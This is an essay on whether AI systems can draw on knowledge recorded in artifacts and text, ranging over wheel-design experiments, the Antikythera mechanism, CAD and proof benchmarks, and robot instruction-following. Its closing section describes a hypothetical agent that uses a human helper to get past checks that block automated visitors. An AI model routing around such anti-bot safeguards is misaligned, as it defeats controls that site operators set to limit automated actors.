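An object can also work when its maker is wrong about why it works. Baird mentions the physicist M. S. Livingston, who focused the beam of a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, by adding thin pieces of metal to its magnet. Livingston mistakenly thought he was correcting irregularities in a magnetic field that ought to be uniform.

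In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people could improve a device without learning how it worked. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-meter track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could set at any of 12 positions, which made 20,736 possible arrangements. The arrangement affected the wheel's speed in two ways. A wheel with its weights near the hub is easier to spin, and a wheel with extra weight high on one side at the start gets an early push as that side falls.

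Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. But participants' understanding didn't improve. When asked which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs, the first people got an average of 4.6 right and the last got 4.5.

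In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel go faster. These chains improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that covered neither. People who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. In this experiment, the wheels were a better record of what worked than the written theories were. Systems that learn from text may therefore learn poor explanations, even from people who made something that works.

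Later researchers disputed the finding about understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a group that repeated the experiment in Lyon, explains that the original test included the answer "no difference", which was never correct. Participants may have assumed it was correct about a third of the time and lost points by choosing it. The Lyon group used tests without this option and found that understanding improved along with speed.

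*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the wheel experiment again, in Gothenburg with 90 people. Speeds rose as before. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were not related to speed, but people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. The theories, graded from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per person over the first four people in a chain. Högberg and colleagues call the original test flawed because participants practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

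The better theories may not reflect better understanding, because everyone after the first person received the previous theory and could copy its good parts. Even if the last person in a chain understood the wheel perfectly, someone who received only the finished wheel would learn the positions of its four weights but not the reasons for them.

Knowing why a procedure works starts to matter when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by following steps whose purposes they don't know. The steps work as long as conditions stay the same, but if the usual materials run out, someone who knows what each step is for is much better placed to find a substitute. Similarly, a person can copy an artifact without understanding it, but will usually need to understand it to apply its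 design to a new problem.

### Reading the Antikythera mechanism

The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator made of bronze gears, shows how much investigators can recover from an object whose makers are long dead. It was found in a shipwreck in 1901. Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, report that only about a third of it survives, in 82 corroded fragments with 30 gears. Researchers used X-ray scans from 2005 to work out the back of the machine, and Freeth and colleagues then proposed a reconstruction of the front, which displayed the Sun, Moon and planets.

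The reconstruction combines information from several places:

| Where it came from | What it provided |
|---|---|
| The object | Numbers of teeth; holes and broken pillars on the main wheel, which showed that it carried other gears; the space available for them |
| Its inscriptions | The order of the planets; a display with rings and "little spheres"; numbers for the cycles of Venus and Saturn |
| Outside astronomy | Babylonian figures for the planets' cycles; Greek theories that explained planetary motion by combining circles |
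| The researchers' own proposals | Gears for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun's variable motion; a pointer for the places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's |

Venus shows how these fit together. Its position relative to the Sun, as seen from Earth, repeats in a cycle. Babylonian astronomers had a rough figure for this, 5 cycles in 8 years, and a very accurate one, 720 cycles in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so a machine using the accurate figure would need a gear with 1,151 teeth. The scans revealed the number 462 in the inscription about Venus, and researchers worked out that it belonged to a previously unknown figure, 289 cycles in 462 years. This is nearly as accurate, and both numbers are products of small primes: 289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11.

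One fragment contains a gear that originally had 63 teeth, or 3 × 3 × 7. Freeth and colleagues propose that it belonged to Venus and was driven by gears with 51, 44 and 34 teeth, which are lost. Relative to the main wheel, which turns once a year, the 63-tooth gear would then turn

(51/44) × (34/63) = 1734/2772 = 289/462

times a year, which is exactly the cycle in the inscription. (A fifth gear passes on the motion without changing the ratio.) Without the inscription, the 63-tooth gear could have belonged to many different trains of gears. Without the gear, the inscription would have given the cycle but no evidence of how the machine produced it.

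Understanding the eclipse dial also required both kinds of evidence. Freeth (2014), in *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine*, explains that symbols around a spiral dial mark the type and time of each eclipse, with letters that refer to longer inscriptions. New readings of both led him to revise much of the earlier published research on them.

Measuring an artifact can sometimes correct an assumption that came from outside it. Freeth and colleagues show a ring on the front of the Antikythera mechanism as the 365-day Egyptian calendar. Only part of the ring survives, with a row of small holes beneath it. Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, calculated how many holes the full circle had. The surviving part has a radius of about 77.3 mm, so the full circle was about 486 mm around. The holes are about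 1.37 mm apart, which gives about 355 holes. When Woan and Bayley allowed for cracks that had shifted the pieces, their best estimates were 354 and 355, and they ruled out 365. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so if each hole stood for a day, the ring was probably a lunar calendar.

Woan and Bayley worked entirely from coordinates that other researchers had measured on X-ray images. A text-only model could in principle do the same calculation from the same numbers. But someone first has to turn the object into numbers correctly. Early researchers, for example, thought the fragment with the 63-tooth gear contained two gears, because its axle had split.

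The Antikythera mechanism may not have worked. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated its gears on a computer. With perfectly made gears, the triangular teeth caused only small errors. With the irregularities that Mike Edmunds had measured in the scans, the simulated machine would probably have jammed or stopped within about 120 days. Either the mechanism never worked, or its original gears were more accurate than the measured ones. Szigety and Arenas doubt that anyone would have built such a complex machine if it didn't work, and they question whether the measured errors are original. Two thousand years of corrosion could explain the difference.

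This is a difficult case for Baird. If an artifact bears knowledge only when it works, the fragments bear none now, and the mechanism may never have borne any, because it may never have worked. Yet researchers have learned a great deal about Greek astronomy from the fragments. The view that objects are evidence of their makers' knowledge explains this more easily.

### Recognizing what an object can do

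People can also see uses in an object that its maker never intended. An *affordance* is an action that an object makes possible for a given body. For example, an adult can sit on a crate, but an elephant can't. People mostly write about what human bodies can do, so a robot with a different body would have to adjust their descriptions.

The psychologist Arthur Glenberg has long argued that understanding language requires knowledge of affordances. In 2000 he and David Robertson compared people's judgments about unusual uses of objects with those of a program that learned word vectors from text. In Millhouse and colleagues' description of this line of research, the task might be to judge whether "Alice used a map to fan the flames" makes more sense than the same sentence with "rock". People can tell that a map would work, even if they have never used one this way, but the program had trouble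 telling suitable objects from unsuitable ones. Glenberg argued that people mentally simulate the action, while the program had only word patterns.

In 2022 Glenberg and Cameron Jones reported similar tests on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. All three had trouble, though GPT-3 did best. Some of the original sentences may have been in GPT-3's training text, which would have inflated its score. Another researcher objected that knowledge of causes might be more basic than affordances, since people can work out that the Moon would melt if it fell into the Sun, though nobody can interact with the Moon in that way. Glenberg replied that people might reason by analogy with familiar experiences, such as putting ice in a hot drink.

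These models are far too old to show what text-only training can achieve today. A later model, Gemma 2, was also tested on which things an action can be done to, and its internal states distinguished cleaning a car from cleaning a cloud about as people do. But that experiment compared ordinary events with impossible ones. Recognizing that a map would work for fanning a fire is a different task, because that use is unusual but possible.

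### Can AI systems design parts that work together?

Physical assemblies are a harder test, because a sentence about a part can sound right even if the part doesn't fit. *AssemblyWorld* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that includes furniture, industrial machines and broken objects. The agents receive real IKEA instructions for some of the furniture and a series of diagrams for the machines. They receive no reference for the broken objects, so they have to rely on the shapes of the pieces. A design like this could help distinguish between what a system gets from an object and what it gets from the instructions.

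*CAD-bench* tests the reverse of reading an artifact. It asks models to design one, using code for *computer-aided design* (CAD), the software in which engineers draw and model parts. Its 17 tasks range from a cube to a gearbox. A program measures the result and, for the gearboxes, simulates whether turning one gear makes the others turn. Some models had to write the code in one attempt, while others worked as agents that could run their code and revise it. These were the average scores in tests from April 2026:

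| Tasks | Example | One attempt | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cube | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | L-shaped bracket | 75% | 85% |
| Hard | Small screw | 59% | 76% |
| Functional | Gearbox | 4% | 14% |

The two groups used different sets of models, so the agents' higher scores may not come entirely from running their code. Scores differ much more between objects that only need the right shape and objects that have to work. For a gearbox that turns motion through a right angle, the agents' code produced a valid object 97 percent of the time, but the average score was 4 percent. To check the scoring, the researchers also submitted a solid bar of roughly the right overall size, with holes in plausible places for the axles. It scored zero because nothing in it could turn.

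The models tested had presumably trained on many descriptions of gears and could probably have stated what a gearbox does, but they failed to apply that knowledge to a particular shape. However, there were only four functional tasks, and systems differed widely on them despite the low averages, with the best agent averaging 48 percent. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and other recent models.

### Software as an artifact

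A computer program is an artifact that is also text, so a text-only model can receive all of it, without the losses of a photograph or scan. Code also often includes some of the programmer's explanation, in comments and descriptive names.

Baird compares an artifact's function to a function in mathematics, which pairs inputs with outputs. The comparison fits software very well, because programmers can *port* a program, rewriting it in another language while keeping the same outputs for the same inputs. Dow's engineers did something similar when they replaced film with electronic sensors. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days.

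Software also makes it easy to check a guess about how it works. If a model infers that a piece of old code rounds prices down to the nearest cent, it can run the code on $2.999 and check whether the result is $2.99. After porting the code, it can run both versions on thousands of prices and look for differences. Researchers can't check their ideas about the Antikythera mechanism this way, because there is no working original to compare with a reconstruction.

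Running a program doesn't reveal everything about it. Two programs can agree on every input someone tries and differ on the next one. Tests also don't show why the programmer wrote it that way. If a program waits half a second before sending a message, a test will reveal the delay but not whether it protects an old printer from overload or is left over from a problem that no longer exists. If the delay does protect the printer, someone who removes it may find out only when the printer fails.

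### Is testing a form of grounding?

A system that changes a program, runs it and reads the result gets something close to sensorimotor grounding for words such as "file", "loop" and "error", even though it receives only text. Harnad might still object that the system has to understand the error message first, but it can also learn what the message means by seeing which changes make it go away.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, tests used as rewards during training can give a model's internal states new functions, but tests that a finished model runs while doing a job don't, because they leave its weights unchanged. The user may not care about this difference, since a test can catch the same mistake in either case.

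Testing software doesn't extend this grounding to physical things. A program that controls a lathe can pass every software test and still break the cutting tool, because the tests don't cut any steel. A simulator narrows the gap by letting a system try out a gear and find that it jams, but people decide what the simulator includes. Szigety and Arenas had to assume the clearance between the Antikythera gears, and found that simulated gears jammed if it was less than about 10 percent of the height of a tooth and disengaged if it was more than about 90 percent. A system that learned about gears from their program would learn a real constraint, but nothing about bronze wearing down, because they didn't model wear as a cause of failure.

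## How far can AI systems put recorded knowledge to use?

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI systems can apply recorded knowledge because it has none of the physical parts that software tests leave out. A proof is correct if every step follows from the earlier ones. An open problem has no recorded answer, so a model can't solve one just by repeating its training data.

### Open problems in mathematics

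In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. He or she counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI systems and people working with them. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly one in eleven.

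Only 78 of the 372 results (21 percent) are counterexamples. A fast search might find a counterexample without much understanding, since a single exception disproves a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The most famous of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and therefore how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that he wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof had 17 million lines, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it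 with several checking programs. People soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

These solutions make heavy use of earlier work. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. GeekWeek's Polish report *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* adds that many of the solution papers combine ideas from distant fields and draw on more knowledge than one person could have.

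The Riemann results follow the same pattern. In October, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In an announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the full proof descends from an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified case, and he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

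Sometimes a model succeeded by avoiding the usual approach. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's model proved without such a definition that no algorithm exists for fractions either.

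This is strong evidence that AI systems can apply what people have recorded. It is also easier to interpret than the example of the carpenter's chisel, because a proof checker doesn't silently correct a bad plan. It is weaker evidence about learning from text alone, since the leading models of 2026 have also been trained on images.

### Why mathematics says little about knives and colors

Newman's objection, that a pattern of relations can't determine which things it is about, hardly matters in mathematics. For example, the rotations of a square and the ways of shuffling a deck of cards both obey the rules that define a *group*. A theorem about all groups is true of both, so a model can prove it without specifying which one it is about. With colors, it matters which things the words refer to, because a robot that had matched "red" to green things would bring the wrong mug when asked for a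 red one.

Proofs are also unusually easy to check. A program can detect a wrong step within seconds, so the model can try again, and developers can use the same checks as rewards in training. Whether advice about sharpening a knife is good depends on the steel, so no program can check it this way.

Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the symbols match the question. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where AI agents work on open problems. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, an agent can give a valid proof of something else, and the site keeps a separate category for these cases. The Lean statement of OpenAI's weaker Riemann result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so, as Leech and colleagues point out, there is little room for this kind of mistake. The person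 checking those lines still has to know what the original problem meant.

Defector places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive, and argues that physics is partly safe from AI because experiments decide between theories. Its example, an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, is weak evidence because physicists haven't produced one either. The argument about experiments is stronger, since calculation can show what a theory predicts, but testing the prediction requires measurement. A model can use measurements that people have already recorded, but it needs instruments to make new ones.

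### Does mathematics rest on bodily experience?

The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez would object to treating mathematics as independent of the senses. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argued that people use metaphor to build mathematical ideas out of bodily experience. In their account, children learn addition by putting collections of objects together and by taking steps along a path. People then understand sets as containers, and infinity by imagining that an endless process, such as counting, has a final result.

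If they are right, a model that proves theorems without ever having put two piles of blocks together has skipped the foundation. One possible answer is that the foundation matters only for how people learn, not for all thinkers. Lean can check a proof about infinite sets without a concept of a container, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on the container metaphor.

Discovering a proof could still depend on bodily experience. Mathematicians write that a sequence "approaches" a limit or that a point lies "inside" a set, and a model trained on millions of such sentences may have learned useful habits of thought from people with bodies. Lakoff and Núñez could then say that the models get their grounding from human writers. This is plausible, but it would mean that people can pass on the benefit of bodily experience in writing, which skeptics about text-only models usually doubt. A fairer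 test would be to train a model only on formal proofs, without any ordinary language, and see whether it was worse at finding new ones.

### Models that can define a concept but not use it

The mathematical results contrast sharply with a finding in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

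The definition of Potemkin understanding starts from how exams work. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a person or model accepts *x* as a correct definition or example of a concept and 0 if not, and let *f*\* be the correct version. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on the whole set agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone, which would be enough to show that a person understood the concept, but differs elsewhere.

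The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether an example of a concept was genuine, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The *Potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. The researchers doubled this share for the yes-or-no judgments, so that guessing would score 1.

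Three of the seven models had not been trained on images: Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average rate for each group.

| Task | Three text-only models | Four models trained on images | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Editing examples | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 0.55 failure rate for judging is doubled, so the models misjudged about 28 percent of the examples, compared with half for random guessing. The rates for writing and editing are not doubled, so the models failed about 40 percent of those tasks.

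These failures probably have little to do with the senses. The two groups in the table have almost identical results, though they also differ in size and training. Qwen2-VL, which had the highest rate for both judging and writing, was trained on images. Game theory also needs no particular sense, so sight wouldn't obviously help a model that misuses the idea of a dominant strategy. Rhyme, however, depends on sound, and a model that receives words as tokens has to learn from text which words sound alike.

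The definition also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. This assumption is reasonable for haiku but less so for psychological biases, where models had to judge posts from an online forum and experts decided the right answers. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a friend's story. GPT-4o's rhyming error is more striking, because few people would explain the rhyme scheme correctly, break it and then notice the mistake.

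All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer evidence comes from different tests. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares two small OpenAI models in simulated markets where competitors choose their locations. Over 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy 37 times but carried it out only once. The newer GPT-5-mini described it 36 times and carried it out 20 times, so its advantage was almost entirely in carrying out the strategy it could describe.

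*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long written procedures, such as assigning medical codes to diagnoses and applying sentencing guidelines, and reports gaps in how well the models follow them. Together with the mathematical results, this suggests that the ability to apply knowledge varies greatly with the task. A model can apply a theorem in a field where nobody had thought to use it and still misapply a rule deep in a manual. One likely reason is that the mathematician's agent can check each step, while a person coding diagnoses has no program that reports a wrong code.

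### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Acting is harder to test because it needs a robot. Many robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate". A typical model works like this:

1. A vision network divides the camera image into small squares and converts each square into a vector.
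2. The software splits the instruction into tokens and converts those into vectors too, so that one network can process the image and the words together.
3. The network's layers combine the two, which lets information about the word "bowl" affect how the model treats the part of the image that shows the bowl.
4. The model produces seven numbers. Three give the distance the gripper should move in each direction, three give how far it should turn, and one tells it to open or close.
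5. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

RT-2 and OpenVLA produce these numbers as if they were words. Both models divide the range of each movement into 256 steps and represent each step with its own token. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm forward or back at a time, each step covers about 0.04 cm, and moving 2 cm forward is step 179. The model can then learn to move as it learned to write, by predicting the next token. The correct tokens come from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Many later models produce the numbers directly, often for several movements at once.

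Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, because recordings of robots are scarce. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations missing from its robot recordings, compared with 32 percent for RT-1, an earlier model without that training. RT-2 was also much larger than RT-1, but a version of RT-2 trained from scratch on only the robot recordings did very poorly, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

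RT-2 could also use knowledge that its robot recordings lacked. When researchers asked for something to hammer a nail with, it chose a rock, the kind of unusual use that gave older language models trouble. But the researchers found that the text and images didn't teach RT-2 new movements. It could reach for a new object for a new reason, but only with movements like those in the recordings.

Models that handle images and words well don't necessarily control robots well either. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which models' scores on ordinary vision-language tests didn't predict how well they controlled a robot. In that study, the bottleneck was the part that converts images into vectors.

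### Does the robot follow the instruction?

A robot can succeed at a task without using its instructions. Xie and Alanwar tested for this by changing the instructions in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They first tested OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA, in 21,350 attempts.

In one group of tasks, the same scene allows ten different goals, so the robot can identify its goal only from the instruction. In another group, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a robot trained on these tasks can identify the task from the arrangement and ignore the instruction. The researchers kept each scene unchanged but replaced its instruction with that of another task that was possible there. They then ran the same test on π0.5, a model from a different family.

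| What the robot did after the change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scene: followed the new instruction | 97% | 97% |
| Scene unique to one task: followed the new instruction | 0% | 28% |
| Scene unique to one task: did the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |

When the scene alone revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT completely ignored the new instruction, and it did just as well when the instruction was gibberish. The instruction affected π0.5, but not usefully, since the model completed neither task in 42 percent of attempts. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the groups of tasks together still scored 98 percent in the shared scene and 0 percent in the others, so having a separate model for each group wasn't the cause.

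The 97 percent shows that OpenVLA-OFT can connect words with objects and movements. Elsewhere, the words didn't affect its actions because it could do well in training without them. A person in the same position would probably notice that someone had asked for the butter instead of the milk, but the model's failure reflects the choice of training tasks more than any general inability to link language with action.

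Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm that models ignore instructions whenever the image gives the answer. They trained a version of OpenVLA on the shared scene with a square in the corner of every image, whose color identified the task. When the instruction and the square conflicted, this model still followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without the squares. When the instruction was gibberish, the model trained with squares did the task the square indicated only 7 or 8 percent of the time.

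The researchers argue that the original model could already use instructions, so it didn't need to learn the color code during training. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers can't help reading the word "red" when they try to name the green ink it is printed in. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the prediction had failed. The experiments were also all done in simulation, with one family of tasks.

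### How reliable are robots outside their training?

Small changes can make robot models fail much more often, according to results Xie and Alanwar collected from several groups. Rewording an instruction lowered the success rates of five models by 22 to 52 percentage points. Changing the camera's position or the robot's starting state could cut success from 95 percent to below 30. In another study, models that succeeded 90 percent of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks failed every time after researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

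A model that fails when its camera is moved can't yet use a manual written for people, because kitchens look different from one another. In June 2026, Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. He said that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug because this requires dealing with the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them.

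A model also has to handle conflicts between what it learned from text and what an image shows. Xie and Alanwar recolored objects in photographs, for example by making a banana purple, and asked six vision-language models what color the objects were. The models gave the color in the picture for 64 to 79 percent of the clear images. Knowledge of an object's usual color interfered only a little. Naming the banana in the question, instead of calling it "the object", made the correct answer 4 to 9 percentage points less likely.

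The models relied on text more heavily when they had to estimate the position of a mark on a ruler. They received a picture of the mark and a sentence that gave a slightly wrong range for its position. Depending on the model, between 39 and 78 percent of the answers were exactly the midpoint of that range. Relying on text this way is a problem for a robot that works from a manual. If the manual gives a blade's thickness as 2 mm but the blade in the gripper is 3 mm thick, the robot has to rely on its camera instead.

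### The case for world models

Some researchers think robots need a different foundation, a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Before moving, a robot can use one to predict the results of several possible actions and choose the action whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start a company in this field, describes a world model in the ABC News report as letting an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

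Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, puts more emphasis on space. She contrasts language models, which learn statistical patterns in text, with world models, which learn how surfaces reflect light, what a garden would look like from a viewpoint that nobody has photographed, and how objects react when something pushes them. Models struggled with similar questions in tests that involved matching views of a machine part and folding shapes.

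The best evidence for this approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former laboratory at Meta developed. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Xie and Alanwar report that it could pick up and place objects in two laboratories without any training there, succeeding 65 to 80 percent of the time depending on the object. They also describe mimic-video, which used a video-generating model instead of a vision-language model and needed about a tenth as much robot data.

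These results show that a robot can learn to handle objects without language, but not that it can use a book without language. V-JEPA 2 received its goals as pictures of the desired result. A picture of a sharp knife looks much like a picture of a blunt one, so the robot would still need the manual to learn that the sharpening angle should be 15 degrees.

Video is also a record that people made. A million hours of it contain many movements that nobody has described in words, including some of a butcher's wrist movements. World models trained on video may therefore give machines access to somatic tacit knowledge that is missing from text. But a video of someone sharpening a knife doesn't directly show how hard they are pressing.

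*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) proposes that AI systems should learn as children do, by exploring the world with a body and only later learning to read. Its example is an early captioning system from Li's laboratory, which described a photograph of a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. Stefik and Price argue that people know from experience that a real horse wouldn't stand still on a pedestal. But someone could learn that from a book, and the system dates from about 2015, so its mistake is poor evidence that later models need to learn as children do. Stefik and Price also acknowledge that AI systems trained this way had not yet surpassed children younger than toddlers.

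### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as the ability to pursue goals, predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They think language models have already shown that prediction requires no grounding. In their view the other three abilities do require it, because a system can't tell good results from bad ones, or causes from coincidences, unless something outside its symbols responds to what it does. They argue that something digital can provide that response.

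Mathematics fits this argument well because a proof checker has fixed rules, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and responds to each attempt. If an agent learns from a proof checker, its mathematical symbols are grounded by Ma and Narayanan's definition. They would not be grounded by Harnad's stricter definition, because the agent hasn't learned to recognize or handle any physical thing.

Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet to show what an intelligence without a body could do. The model can write and run programs, keep notes in files, and talk to a cooperative person. Its goal is to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell software or fix other people's code, compare how much each kind of work brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. They conclude that the model could complete tasks as complex as the person could.

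The conclusion depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, which leaves out physical skill. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. They also think artificial intelligence will probably appear first in systems with bodies, because a sufficiently rich digital world is hard to build. LeCun and Li could accept most of this, since they are mainly concerned with machines that deal with space and objects.

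Their imaginary agent also has some access to a body, through a helper who will do whatever it asks as long as all the ideas come from the agent. In the example, the helper transfers money and gets past checks that block automated visitors. If the goal were a sharp knife, the agent could read the manual, work out the angle and tell the helper when to turn the blade over, but the helper would have to judge by feel how hard to press.
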